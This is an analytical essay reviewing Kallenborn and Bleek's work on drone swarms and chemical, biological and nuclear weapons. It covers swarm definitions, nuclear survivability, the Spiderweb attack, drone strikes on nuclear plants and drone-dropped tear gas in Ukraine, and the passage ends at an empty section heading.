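# Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek on drone swarms and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

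## The article and its definition of a drone swarm

In the journal article *Swarming Destruction*, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek asked what drone swarms could mean for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for the defence against them. A drone swarm is, roughly, a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons make them ill, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, and nuclear weapons produce a nuclear explosion. These weapons have little in common physically, but an attacker has to get each of them to a target, and Kallenborn and Bleek expected swarms to matter most for delivery.

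Kallenborn was then an independent analyst who wrote on CBRN terrorism, radical environmental terrorism and drones. Bleek taught at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey and had advised the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. The *Nonproliferation Review*, which ran the article in volume 25, numbers 5–6, belongs to the same institute. The issue is dated 2018, but the article went online in January 2019. The journal's contents page, Nonproliferation Review (2019), lists it under a different subtitle from the one the authors use, so readers following up citations may mistake it for two articles.

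In February 2019, Kallenborn and Bleek published a shorter version of the article, *Drones of Mass Destruction*, on the defence website War on the Rocks. Kallenborn (2020) reprinted the journal article's section defining a swarm, including its notes, at the front of *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a US Air Force monograph on that separate question.

### A conceptual assessment

Kallenborn and Bleek used open sources to describe what coordinated drones could do, or might soon do. They also examined what makes CBRN weapons hard to deliver or hard to stop, and reasoned about how drones could affect those difficulties. They built no model, ran no experiment and assigned no probabilities. In the shorter version, they say that some of the applications are already possible and others are "futuristic, but plausible." A study like this can establish that a possibility deserves attention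 and what it would depend on, but it cannot rank the possibilities by likelihood, and readers can easily mistake a long list of them for a forecast.

In the notes to the reprinted section, Kallenborn and Bleek cite a Pentagon press release about a test to support their claim that a swarm can adjust itself after losing members. They cite a magazine report on four US Navy boats practising harbour defence for their expectation that larger armed platforms will become viable. They cite a 2017 laboratory paper on robots that merge into bigger robots for the remark that swarms can take in new members, and a 2011 paper on small surveillance aircraft for the remark that swarms at the time mostly carried sensors. The other sources include a meta-analysis of how people manage groups of drones, a 2005 paper on software for coordinating teams of aircraft, several pieces on whether Moore's law is ending,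 and an earlier article by Kallenborn.

This evidence is a decent basis for saying that by 2018 engineers could get small vehicles to share information and act on it. It supports little about war, because laboratory tests involve no enemy and a press release from the organisation that ran a test is not an evaluation of it. Kallenborn and Bleek also cite no trial of a swarm in a CBRN role in that section. They are extrapolating, too, when they expect swarms to keep growing. They think swarm size is limited mainly by the difficulty of handling information among more drones, and they expect computing power to keep raising that limit, though they admit in a note that the pace may slow.

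### The definition, condition by condition

Kallenborn and Bleek define a drone swarm as multiple unmanned platforms or weapons deployed for a shared objective and "autonomously altering their behavior based on communication with one another."

"Multiple" means two or more. (A late-2025 survey of the field in The Cipher Brief reports that experts want at least three.) The platforms may fly, float or drive, and they may be existing weapons that engineers have modified to communicate. They need a shared objective but need not be close together, so drones miles apart form one swarm if they are working on the same task and exchanging information that affects what they do. The last condition, which contains nearly everything distinctive about the definition, is that the exchange must change the drones' behaviour without a person ordering each change.

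The definition includes swarms that are unarmed, made up of different kinds of drones, or not fully autonomous. Kallenborn and Bleek expect the most useful swarms to mix roles, with some drones carrying sensors and others carrying weapons, relaying signals or serving as decoys. They imagine a commander receiving the parts like a box of Legos. They also allow in a note that a human may still approve decisions to fire. Kallenborn's later category of armed, fully autonomous drone swarms is therefore a subset of the swarms defined here.

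Even two unarmed surveillance drones on the same job would meet this definition if they shared their positions and steered apart. But Kallenborn and Bleek go on to expect much more of swarms, including the ability to divide up roles, replace lost members and revise a plan in the middle of a mission. A system can therefore meet the definition and still do almost nothing that their argument requires. Much of the later dispute over whether swarms "exist" comes from writers who use a stricter definition without saying so.

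### Mass, swarms and swarming

The authors distinguish a swarm from what they call drones en masse, meaning many drones used at once that do not communicate autonomously with one another. People coordinate these drones, either live or by programming them beforehand. Kallenborn and Bleek give three reasons why the difference matters, even though the two might look identical to people under attack.

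Human attention is one limit on using many drones that cannot coordinate with each other. Kallenborn and Bleek cite a meta-analysis by Amy Hocraffer and Chang Nam, which found that swarms put heavy cognitive demands on operators and that the swarm's level of autonomy is the main factor in whether a human controller is a strength or a weakness. Human limits also constrain swarms, but they matter more when the drones cannot coordinate. This argument is persuasive for live control but less so for drones programmed in advance, because people make the decisions before launch and the number of drones can be very large. However, preprogrammed drones cannot respond when something changes.

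Swarms also have vulnerabilities that drones en masse do not. A defender can attack the communication between members of a swarm or exploit weaknesses in the algorithms that control it. With drones en masse, a defender may still cut their link to the operator. A swarm could route its data through a central hub to lower the risk, but Kallenborn and Bleek think this would reduce its range and responsiveness and give the defender an obvious target.

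The last reason for the distinction is that coordination is difficult. Almost anyone can buy several commercial drones and fly them at once, but getting them to communicate and adapt is a serious engineering problem, especially for groups without a state's resources. Kallenborn and Bleek's later work on terrorism keeps a softer form of the distinction. *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2023) considers drones used en masse and drones coordinated "in cruder or more sophisticated ways," which treats coordination as a matter of degree. That seems right, and it fits the cases below better than a strict division does.

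Swarming is also an old tactic. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a RAND study by Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), describes it as a deliberately structured way of striking from all directions, with sustained pulses of force or fire from close in and from a distance. Its examples include the Mongol horse archers of the 12th and 13th centuries. Drone swarms suit the tactic because their members can disperse and converge quickly, but a drone swarm that searches the sea in a long line is not using it.

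### Three early cases

The best early candidate for a true swarm is Perdix, a small drone first designed by engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense announced that three F/A-18 fighters had released 103 of them over China Lake, California, the previous October. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said that the drones were not preprogrammed, that each communicated with every other, and that the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left. If that description is accurate, Perdix easily met the definition. The department also claimed to have confirmed the design's reliability, meaning that the commercial parts had withstood ejection from a fast jet in the cold. That does not show whether the collective behaviour would hold up against an opponent.

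A stranger example is the 2018 Winter Olympics, where a thousand drones drew the Olympic rings, a dove and a snowboarder in the sky. Kallenborn and Bleek use the show in their main text to illustrate how interconnected drones can behave in more complex ways than single ones. According to a note to the reprint, however, the drones followed a programme, did not communicate with one another and "are not true drone swarms." The note defends the example as a picture of what swarms could do. The note is frank, but the example is still poor, because if anything the show demonstrates how much people can do with many drones by planning ahead.

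On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 improvised drones flew at two Russian bases in Syria, ten towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards the naval facility at Tartus. The War Zone's *Russia Says January 5th Attack On Its Syrian Air Base...* called the drones a swarm in its full headline, although the Russian defence ministry's statement, which the article reproduces, speaks only of a massed attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* explained that the label was wrong because the drones flew to fixed satellite coordinates, could not depart from their programmed paths and did not cooperate. In Kallenborn and Bleek's terms, they were drones en masse. Air & Space Magazine reckoned that air defences shot down seven of the drones and that about half got through. The ministry, which was not a neutral source, said that its electronic warfare units had taken control of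 the other six and that the bases suffered no damage. If so, the lack of links between the drones did not protect them from electronic attack, and the advantage that Kallenborn and Bleek see in drones en masse is narrow.

### Have swarms reached the battlefield?

Verbruggen (2021) argued in *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the drones journalists had called swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 did not qualify, because they were remotely controlled or preprogrammed. The same was true of the drones in a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy and in an Indian army display. Verbruggen considered even Perdix a "proto-swarm" at best, and pointed out that most research still took place in simulation or in the laboratory. Outdoor tests used few drones and simple missions. In one, in December 2020, the US military tried swarming technology on only two weapons and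 bombed the wrong target.

This view was reasonable in February 2021 but soon became outdated. In *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter, Kallenborn says that Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May of that year. Better-described evidence comes from Ukraine. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An operator marks out an area and authorises the attack. One drone then scouts and plans a route, while the others coordinate when to strike, and the group adjusts to problems such as a low battery. An officer said that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and tests had involved up to 25.

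On this account, the Ukrainian groups are swarms as Kallenborn and Bleek define them. The drones communicate and change what they do as a result, and the authors expressly allow for the operator's role. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, which is the limit on size that Kallenborn and Bleek had predicted. They had also stressed that dependence on communication makes swarms especially vulnerable to electronic warfare. According to the report, however, the swarm is less exposed to jamming because its members coordinate over short distances. Both can be true, because a swarm adds a new weakness between drones but removes some of the old one between drone and operator. Which effect is greater will depend on the equipment and the opponent.

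Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a drone swarm existed but that "none of it has really come together yet." He applied the stricter test of whether a group of drones could adapt when the target moved or the situation changed.

Small swarms were in regular use by 2026, if the companies that make them are right. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop Swarmer's software, write in *NATO Drones* that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. "Supported" is a loose word, and the figure does not show how many of those missions involved several drones adapting to one another. Other systems are borderline cases. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), a November announcement, describes a system in which one operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep a group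 of cargo drones from colliding. The operator switches between the drones and takes manual control for the final minutes. One of the first battalions to make systematic use of the system doubled its deliveries within a month. Unless the drones also adjust to one another in flight, however, they are flying en masse rather than as a swarm.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether drones form a swarm, because communication between drones is invisible and known mostly to the people who built them. *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* (Butson, 2026) relays the account of a US pilot, shot down over Iran, who described a mass of drones moving like a single organism. The pilot had a concussion, and intelligence officials disagree about what the pilot saw. Even a reliable witness with a good camera could not settle the question, since drones following well-planned routes can look the same.

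According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (August 2026), neither Russia nor Ukraine has reached swarm warfare at scale. Russia sends hundreds of attack drones at a time, but there is no public evidence that they reassign targets or reorganise themselves in flight. Ukraine's drones do coordinate, but only in small groups. The scenarios in Kallenborn and Bleek's War on the Rocks version of the article involve between hundreds and 100,000 drones. Ukraine used 117 drones to strike Russia's strategic bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but Militarnyi notes that they did not act as a collective. People had coordinated the attack through eighteen months of planning.

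## Nuclear forces and nuclear facilities

A nuclear threat is credible only if the weapons could reach their targets despite an enemy's best efforts to stop them. Survivability is the ability of a nuclear force to escape destruction and still deliver its weapons. It matters most for a second strike, a state's retaliation after a nuclear attack. The main danger to survivability is a counterforce strike, an attack on an adversary's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. The United States, Russia and others have several means of delivering nuclear weapons partly because an enemy would struggle to destroy bombers, submarines and land-based missiles all at once.

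Kallenborn and Bleek divide the effects of drone swarms into nuclear offence, which covers whatever helps a warhead reach its target, and nuclear defence, which covers whatever stops it or limits the consequences. In the War on the Rocks version of the article, they find uses for swarms in both and call the overall balance unclear, but they conclude that improvements for defenders "are likely to matter more." They argue that nuclear weapons already do so much damage that better delivery would hardly change nuclear war, and that North Korea may be able to deter the United States with a small, simple arsenal. A good way of stopping nuclear weapons, in their view, would change much more.

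### Stopping missiles, bombers and submarines

Kallenborn and Bleek's most striking proposal is a missile shield made of 100,000 cheap, simple drones forming a dome over a valuable target. They say that any incoming missile would likely hit one of the drones, however fast or manoeuvrable it was. The War on the Rocks version includes no calculation, so the rough estimate here is not theirs. If the drones do not steer to intercept, the expected number of collisions is N × s / A, where N is the number of drones, s is the area around each drone within which the missile would hit it, and A is the area that the drones cover as seen along the missile's path.

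Let s be 3.14 square metres, the area of a circle one metre in radius around each drone. With 100,000 drones, a shield 1 km in radius gives about 0.1 expected collisions, so the missile has roughly a one-in-ten chance of hitting a drone. For a shield 5 km in radius, a more useful size for protecting a city, the chance falls to about one in 250. To expect one collision, the defender would need a million drones for the smaller shield and 25 million for the larger. The claim that a missile would likely hit a drone is therefore wrong for drones that only hover, unless the shield is only about 300 metres in radius.

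The shield would work better if the drones could steer into the warhead's path. For the 5 km shield, each of the 100,000 drones would have to guard a circle about 16 metres in radius to bring the expected number of collisions up to one. That is a short distance for a drone, but the warhead of a long-range missile arrives at kilometres per second, so the defender would have to predict its path very accurately and tell the right drones in time. It matters that the drones form a swarm only if they steer, because tethered balloons would work as well as drones that didn't.

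Kallenborn and Bleek call it an open question whether a collision with a lightweight drone could damage or divert a re-entry vehicle, the casing that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. Heavier drones might do so, but 100,000 of them would no longer be cheap.

Using drones as "air mines" against bombers is more plausible, because bombers are bigger and slower than warheads and even a small drone can badly damage a wing. Kallenborn and Bleek think it would work best against low-flying bombers, which leave the defender less airspace to cover. However, bombers can launch cruise missiles from a distance, and air mines would then have to stop the missiles, which are much smaller targets. Both of Russia's heavy bomber types have launched cruise missiles in the war in Ukraine. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) leaves gravity bombs out of its count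 of Russia's strategic weapons, partly because the older of the two bombers would be unlikely to survive modern air defences.

Submarine hunting would have the largest consequences if it worked, since submarines are hard to find and carry much of the second-strike force. Kallenborn and Bleek suggest that underwater, surface and aerial drones could together locate submarines, follow them, report their positions or attack them. But a swarm depends on communication, and seawater blocks most radio signals, so underwater drones rely largely on sound, which is slow and carries little information. An attacker would also have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. For illustration, if a state has four submarines at sea and a search has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker finds all four only 41 per cent of the time. A single missed submarine could destroy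 many cities.

Calling this defence raises a deeper problem. The state that sends the drones may want only to protect itself, but the submarines' owner sees a threat to its second strike and cannot tell whether the search is a precaution or preparation for a counterforce strike. Kallenborn and Bleek recognise the danger, writing that a state which believes an enemy can defeat its delivery systems may build more weapons and new ways of delivering them, and may act more aggressively in a crisis. Their example is Russia's objection to American missile defences, and it has held up well. Kristensen and colleagues still list Russian fears about those defences among the apparent motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation.

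James Johnson takes the same worry further in his RUSI Journal article *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*. Johnson argues that autonomous weapons, especially swarming drones, will raise the risk of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations, in which a nuclear-armed state fires early because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. If that is right, an improvement in defence could make nuclear war more likely. Johnson was then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Bleek was a fellow, so their agreement may not be fully independent.

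### Helping weapons get through

Swarms could also help nuclear weapons reach their targets without carrying any themselves. Kallenborn and Bleek suggest that drones could spread out to look for mobile air defences and could act as decoys. They point out that Israel has already used drones to fool Syrian air defences by imitating incoming Israeli aircraft. That precedent shows that decoys can work even without a swarm. In their view, coordination would allow larger numbers of decoys and more lifelike movement. Swarms would mainly help bombers and cruise missiles, because small drones cannot accompany a long-range ballistic missile through space.

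Targeting is the more important case. Drones could look for unknown defences before an attack, and cruise missiles might share information in flight and adjust according to which had succeeded. Kallenborn and Bleek expect this to be especially useful for counterforce strikes, which depend on finding every target and hitting it precisely. It would matter less for a second strike or an attack on cities. Better accuracy could also let a state keep fewer warheads and spend less on maintaining them.

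This is hard to reconcile with the premise that better delivery changes little. The premise is persuasive for attacks on cities, where even one warhead getting through would be a catastrophe. It is much weaker for counterforce strikes, where better targeting could decide whether the other side can retaliate. Kallenborn and Bleek class a swarm that helps missiles find mobile launchers as offence and a swarm that finds submarines as defence, but both threaten the target country's ability to retaliate. Their conclusion that defenders' gains matter more is therefore partly a result of how they drew the categories. It would be better to ask whose second strike becomes less secure. They come close to this when they say that swarms could make delivery systems either more or less survivable, depending on who uses them and how.

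Swarms are unlikely to replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Kallenborn argued in the 2020 monograph that a deterrent has to be reliable, and that an enemy can counter even a massive swarm with ordinary weapons or by attacking its information links.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from inside Russia and struck strategic bombers on the ground. The attack bears more directly on the argument about survivability than any earlier event, but the damage is easy to overstate because estimates count different things.

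Ukraine first said it had attacked 41 targets. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, put the likely toll at twelve aircraft: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 intermediate-range bombers and a cargo plane. American officials believed Ukraine had destroyed around ten. Kristensen and colleagues, working from satellite images almost a year later, also counted seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s destroyed, and reported damage to another Tu-95. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked the newer Tu-160, but Liang found no evidence in the imagery that any were destroyed.

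Some published percentages are far higher. *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Ukrainian president's figure of more than 30 per cent of the bombers able to strike Ukrainian cities. Another CSIS article, *Is the Hunt Back On?*, cites experts who thought that Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Even though that estimate includes damaged aircraft and excludes bombers that could not fly, it is hard to reconcile with eleven destroyed bombers. The trade site DroneXL (2026) went further, claiming in a heading that Spiderweb had destroyed the whole airborne part of Russia's deterrent.

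The loss to Russia's nuclear forces was small. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put Russia's fleet at 47 to 58 Tu-95MS and 13 to 15 Tu-160 aircraft at the start of 2025, so the seven aircraft lost were about a tenth of its heavy bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases. If losing a tenth of the bombers made a tenth of those warheads unusable, Russia lost the use of roughly 1 per cent of its deployed strategic warheads. The actual share may be lower, because the remaining bombers could carry some of those warheads.

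Many sources called the drones a swarm, including CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* and the trade site Army Recognition. Other accounts fit Militarnyi's view that the drones were not a swarm. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* says that Ukrainian operatives launched them remotely, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* describes both remote control and AI targeting software, which does not by itself coordinate the drones. The most successful drone attack yet on a nuclear force apparently did not need the swarm technology that Kallenborn and Bleek wrote about.

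The attack does support their broader point that drones can defeat delivery systems, but the War on the Rocks version describes drones obstructing bombers on their way to a target, whereas Ukraine destroyed bombers on the ground. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, reduced Russia's nuclear force as a side effect of fighting a conventional war. The same aircraft and crews that train for nuclear missions had been launching conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

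Spiderweb is weak evidence about second strikes. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* argues that bombers are the smallest and most vulnerable part of the Russian force, and that Russia probably does not expect them to survive a full nuclear war. Russia's second strike depends on submarines and road-mobile missiles, which the drones did not hit. The article argues that successful attacks on those would be far more dangerous, because Russia would probably see them as crossing a significant threshold.

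Under Russia's published 2024 doctrine, as Kristensen and colleagues summarise it, Russia may consider nuclear use if an adversary's actions against critical infrastructure would disrupt its nuclear response, or if it has reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed its border. The attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers came uncomfortably close to the first condition, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of how Russia would interpret the same attack by the United States, which could follow it with a nuclear strike.

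Russia has since adapted. Kristensen and colleagues report that most of the Tu-95s now appear at a single base, Ukrainka, while the Tu-160s are scattered. Countries with smaller arsenals have more reason to worry, because each loss takes a larger share of their forces. *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that the standard for survivability is becoming harder to meet and links this to China's concerns about its own forces. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Chinese strategists had spent years before the attack debating how drones affect nuclear survivability.

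Alarm spread quickly, but the American response has been slower. The day after the attack, the US Air Force chief of staff, General David Allvin, told an industry conference that the United States might wonder what it would do in Russia's place. DroneXL reported in August 2026 that officials at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, were "looking at" counter-drone policy and equipment, a phrase the site suggested was vague. The officials were also working with policymakers to let defenders act as needed to protect strategic assets.

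### Drones at nuclear facilities

Drones can also create a radiological danger without carrying radioactive material, if they damage a site that holds it. Kallenborn noted in 2020 that large numbers of drones could threaten nuclear facilities even if they did not form a true swarm. Incidents since then have involved fewer drones, and sometimes only one.

On 14 February 2025, a drone struck the New Safe Confinement, the steel structure over the reactor destroyed at Chernobyl in 1986. Staff at the site from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, heard the explosion. The IAEA's *Update 275* (2025) recorded a fire and a breach of the outer layer, but normal radiation levels and no casualties. Small fires were still smouldering the next day, according to *Update 276* (2025).

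The lasting damage took much longer to establish. After a full safety assessment, the IAEA's *Update 331* reported in December 2025 that the structure had lost its primary safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that its supporting structure and monitoring systems had no permanent damage. Further temporary repairs were planned for 2026 with help from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, but full restoration must wait until the war ends. Normal radiation readings on the day of an attack therefore don't reliably show how serious it was.

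The gravest incident of 2026 was a drone strike on 17 May at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which caused a fire and cut off external power to one reactor. Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that operators relied on emergency generators for about 24 hours, that nobody was hurt and that radiation stayed normal. Witherspoon and Gregory (2026) reported in *Drone attack on UAE's Barakah more dangerous than Zaporizhzhia* that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Mariano Grossi, considered the attack potentially more dangerous than the situation at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant because the reactors at Barakah were running. Grossi told the UN Security Council that a direct hit could release a large amount of radioactivity and force evacuations and restrictions on food.

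Nobody has independently verified who attacked Barakah, according to the Arms Control Association. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, a press summary of the Council's emergency meeting, refers to Iranian drones without qualification. Emirati defence officials said the drones came from Iraq, which would point to militias backed by Iran. At the emergency meeting, Russia brought up the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 26 May, the Council condemned the strike on Barakah.

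The same uncertainty surrounds Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces have held since March 2022 and whose six reactors are all in cold shutdown. The plant's management said a drone hit a turbine building on 30 May 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'* reports that inspectors found damage that fitted this account, normal radiation levels and burnt optical fibre. The fibre suggests that a person was steering the drone through a cable. Russia blamed Ukraine, which denied responsibility. The IAEA, whose policy is to name an attacker only on indisputable evidence, blamed nobody. This policy protects its access to both sides, but it also means that attackers can expect the agency not to blame them publicly.

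In November, drones killed an electrician from the nuclear plant and a worker from a thermal power plant. Katola (2026) reports in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* that the IAEA again did not name an attacker, while Russia's state nuclear company blamed Ukraine. The agency had by then listed three deaths of plant staff since 29 October, one of them based only on statements by Russian officials.

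Drones are only part of the danger to these sites. According to Cook's *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (2026), Grossi said in mid-November that it would be difficult to overstate concern about the Ukrainian electricity grid and its effect on nuclear safety. Later that month, Zaporizhzhia lost external power and switched to its emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) attributes the cut to reported military activity. It does not say that drones caused the cut, but it says there had been drone alerts at every Ukrainian nuclear plant.

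The IAEA has responded by negotiating local ceasefires so that engineers can make repairs. It had arranged eight before November and was seeking a ninth. Hyatt (2026) reported in *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* that a ceasefire was in effect by 5 December.

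## Chemical and biological weapons, and terrorist use

For chemical and biological weapons, Kallenborn and Bleek expect drone swarms to matter more for offence than for defence, the opposite of what they expect for nuclear weapons. In the War on the Rocks version, they write that swarms could help both sides but "appear to strongly favor offense," and that the technology will probably encourage more states to acquire chemical and biological weapons.

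Kallenborn and Bleek give a military and a moral reason why chemical and biological weapons are marginal in international politics. The weapons are unreliable, because weather and terrain reduce their effect and protective equipment can cancel it. People also object to them because they are indiscriminate and may harm bystanders. Kallenborn and Bleek argue that if drone swarms reduced both faults, governments might reconsider the weapons.

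Swarms would affect delivery, however, and a state must produce a weapon before it can deliver it. The argument is therefore more convincing for states that already have chemical or biological weapons than for those that would have to start a programme.

### Would better weapons be more acceptable?

Unreliability probably explains some of the restraint in using chemical weapons, since a commander who can destroy a position with artillery has little reason to choose a weapon that depends on the wind. But drones improve conventional weapons too. A swarm precise enough to deliver a chemical to the right target could deliver an explosive instead, without breaking a treaty. Swarms would revive the use of chemical weapons only if they improved chemical weapons more than conventional ones, and Kallenborn and Bleek do not show this in the shorter article.

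As evidence for the moral reason, they cite an accident in 1968, when wind carried VX nerve agent from a US Army proving ground in Utah onto a nearby farm and killed thousands of sheep. The accident shows that an uncontrolled release can turn the public against a weapon. Public anger helped prompt the Nixon administration's review of American chemical and biological weapons, which ended the biological programme, although the accident involved a chemical weapon. Opposition had spread from one weapon to a whole category, so making one weapon more precise might not do much to reduce opposition.

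The law also bans chemical weapons as a category. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits their development, production, stockpiling and use, with no exception for accurate ones. It also forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it on rioters. Tear gas usually does far less harm than a bullet, which is legal, so the ban does not depend on how much harm a weapon does.

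Precise use has also drawn condemnation. In 2018, attackers used a nerve agent against one former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in response. Still, a government that already wanted chemical weapons could use greater precision as an excuse, promising few civilian deaths, even if this persuaded nobody else.

For contagious diseases the argument from precision mostly fails, because no delivery system controls whom the first victims infect.

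Kallenborn and Bleek concede much of this. They write that chemical and biological weapons will not necessarily re-emerge even if they become more usable, because the modern versions arose in a different security environment and because law, public opinion and political leaders may all hold states back. That leaves the modest claim that swarms could remove one of several obstacles, which is reasonable but does not support their prediction that proliferation is likely.

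### Tear gas dropped by drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a partial test, because soldiers have reported thousands of attacks with chemical agents, some from drones. The agent that laboratories have confirmed is CS, a common tear gas. The Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* quotes the position of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, that tear gas counts as a chemical weapon if an army uses it as a method of warfare. The legality of using CS therefore depends on what the user intended, and its mildness is no defence.

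The OPCW has published three reports on samples from Ukrainian positions. In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported CS or related compounds in all the grenades Ukraine had collected from dugouts at a second site.

The third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), contains the most direct evidence about a drone. On 28 February 2025, border guards near the village of Mariivka fired at a drone as it approached their position. It came down and burned, and they found two grenades with the wreckage. Two laboratories independently found CS or related compounds in the grenades, but only very low levels on the drone's frame. They found similarly low levels in soil about 15 metres from one of the grenades, so the traces on the frame could have come from the grenades after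 the crash. The evidence that the drone was carrying the grenades therefore rests more on the witnesses and the position of the wreckage than on the chemistry.

Ukraine, not the OPCW, collected these samples. OPCW staff interviewed six people, checked the dates and locations recorded in the digital files, and concluded that Ukrainian officials had kept proper control of the evidence. The chemical was therefore identified independently, but the account of the attack depends mainly on Ukrainian witnesses.

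The laboratories' work did not establish who was responsible. In July 2025, Ukraine (2025) asked the OPCW's director-general to take steps towards an independent mechanism that could identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors of chemical attacks. It then ran its own investigation with technical help from the OPCW. The Associated Press described this as the first investigation to link the tear gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

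The investigation concerned the September 2024 attack that led to the first OPCW report. Investigators concluded that one drone had dropped one CS grenade on a border-guard post, according to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), published in the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine. The OPCW judged their procedures consistent with its standards but did not assign blame. Ukrainian prosecutors have since named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect in a wider series of at least seven grenade attacks, but no court has tried the case.

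Russia denies using banned munitions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Russian envoy's claim that the 79-page Ukrainian report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an Izvestia article, reports that Moscow hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027. The dispute over the Telegram post does not affect the laboratory results, but it matters for attribution because Ukraine's evidence included a video from a pro-Russian channel.

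Ukraine counts about 14,000 chemical attacks since 2022, and Meduza reports that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. Nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed that total. It also includes attacks without drones, since Russian troops have allegedly thrown gas grenades by hand. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

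None of the documented cases involved a swarm. The September 2024 attack and the one at Mariivka each involved a single drone, so neither counted as drones en masse. If Ukraine's account is right, an army brought a banned class of weapon back into regular use with equipment that was already common when Kallenborn and Bleek were writing.

This supports one part of their argument and weakens another. According to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), Western intelligence services found that Russian forces were using the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches. An army that finds a chemical weapon useful may use it despite the law, as Kallenborn and Bleek feared. But Russian forces found the gas useful without a technical breakthrough. They also chose an agent that many people associate with policing, so their choice is little evidence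 of whether any state would return to nerve agents.

Other governments have objected, but the consequences for Russia look small. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot-control agents as a method of warfare, and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators through its own mechanisms (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Most of the OPCW's 193 members did not join the call. In the same week, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, losing to Poland and Estonia, but it still received 46 votes (UNN, 2026, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*).

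After the first OPCW report, RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* called the finding evidence of another Russian breach of the convention. "Breaking point" may be too strong, because Russia still denies the attacks and accuses Ukraine of the same offence, which suggests it expects that admitting them would harm it. The more immediate danger to the taboo is that states learn they can break it repeatedly without serious punishment. Kallenborn and Bleek concentrated on what would make the weapons more attractive and gave less attention to the effects of weak enforcement.

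### Drones that detect chemical and biological weapons

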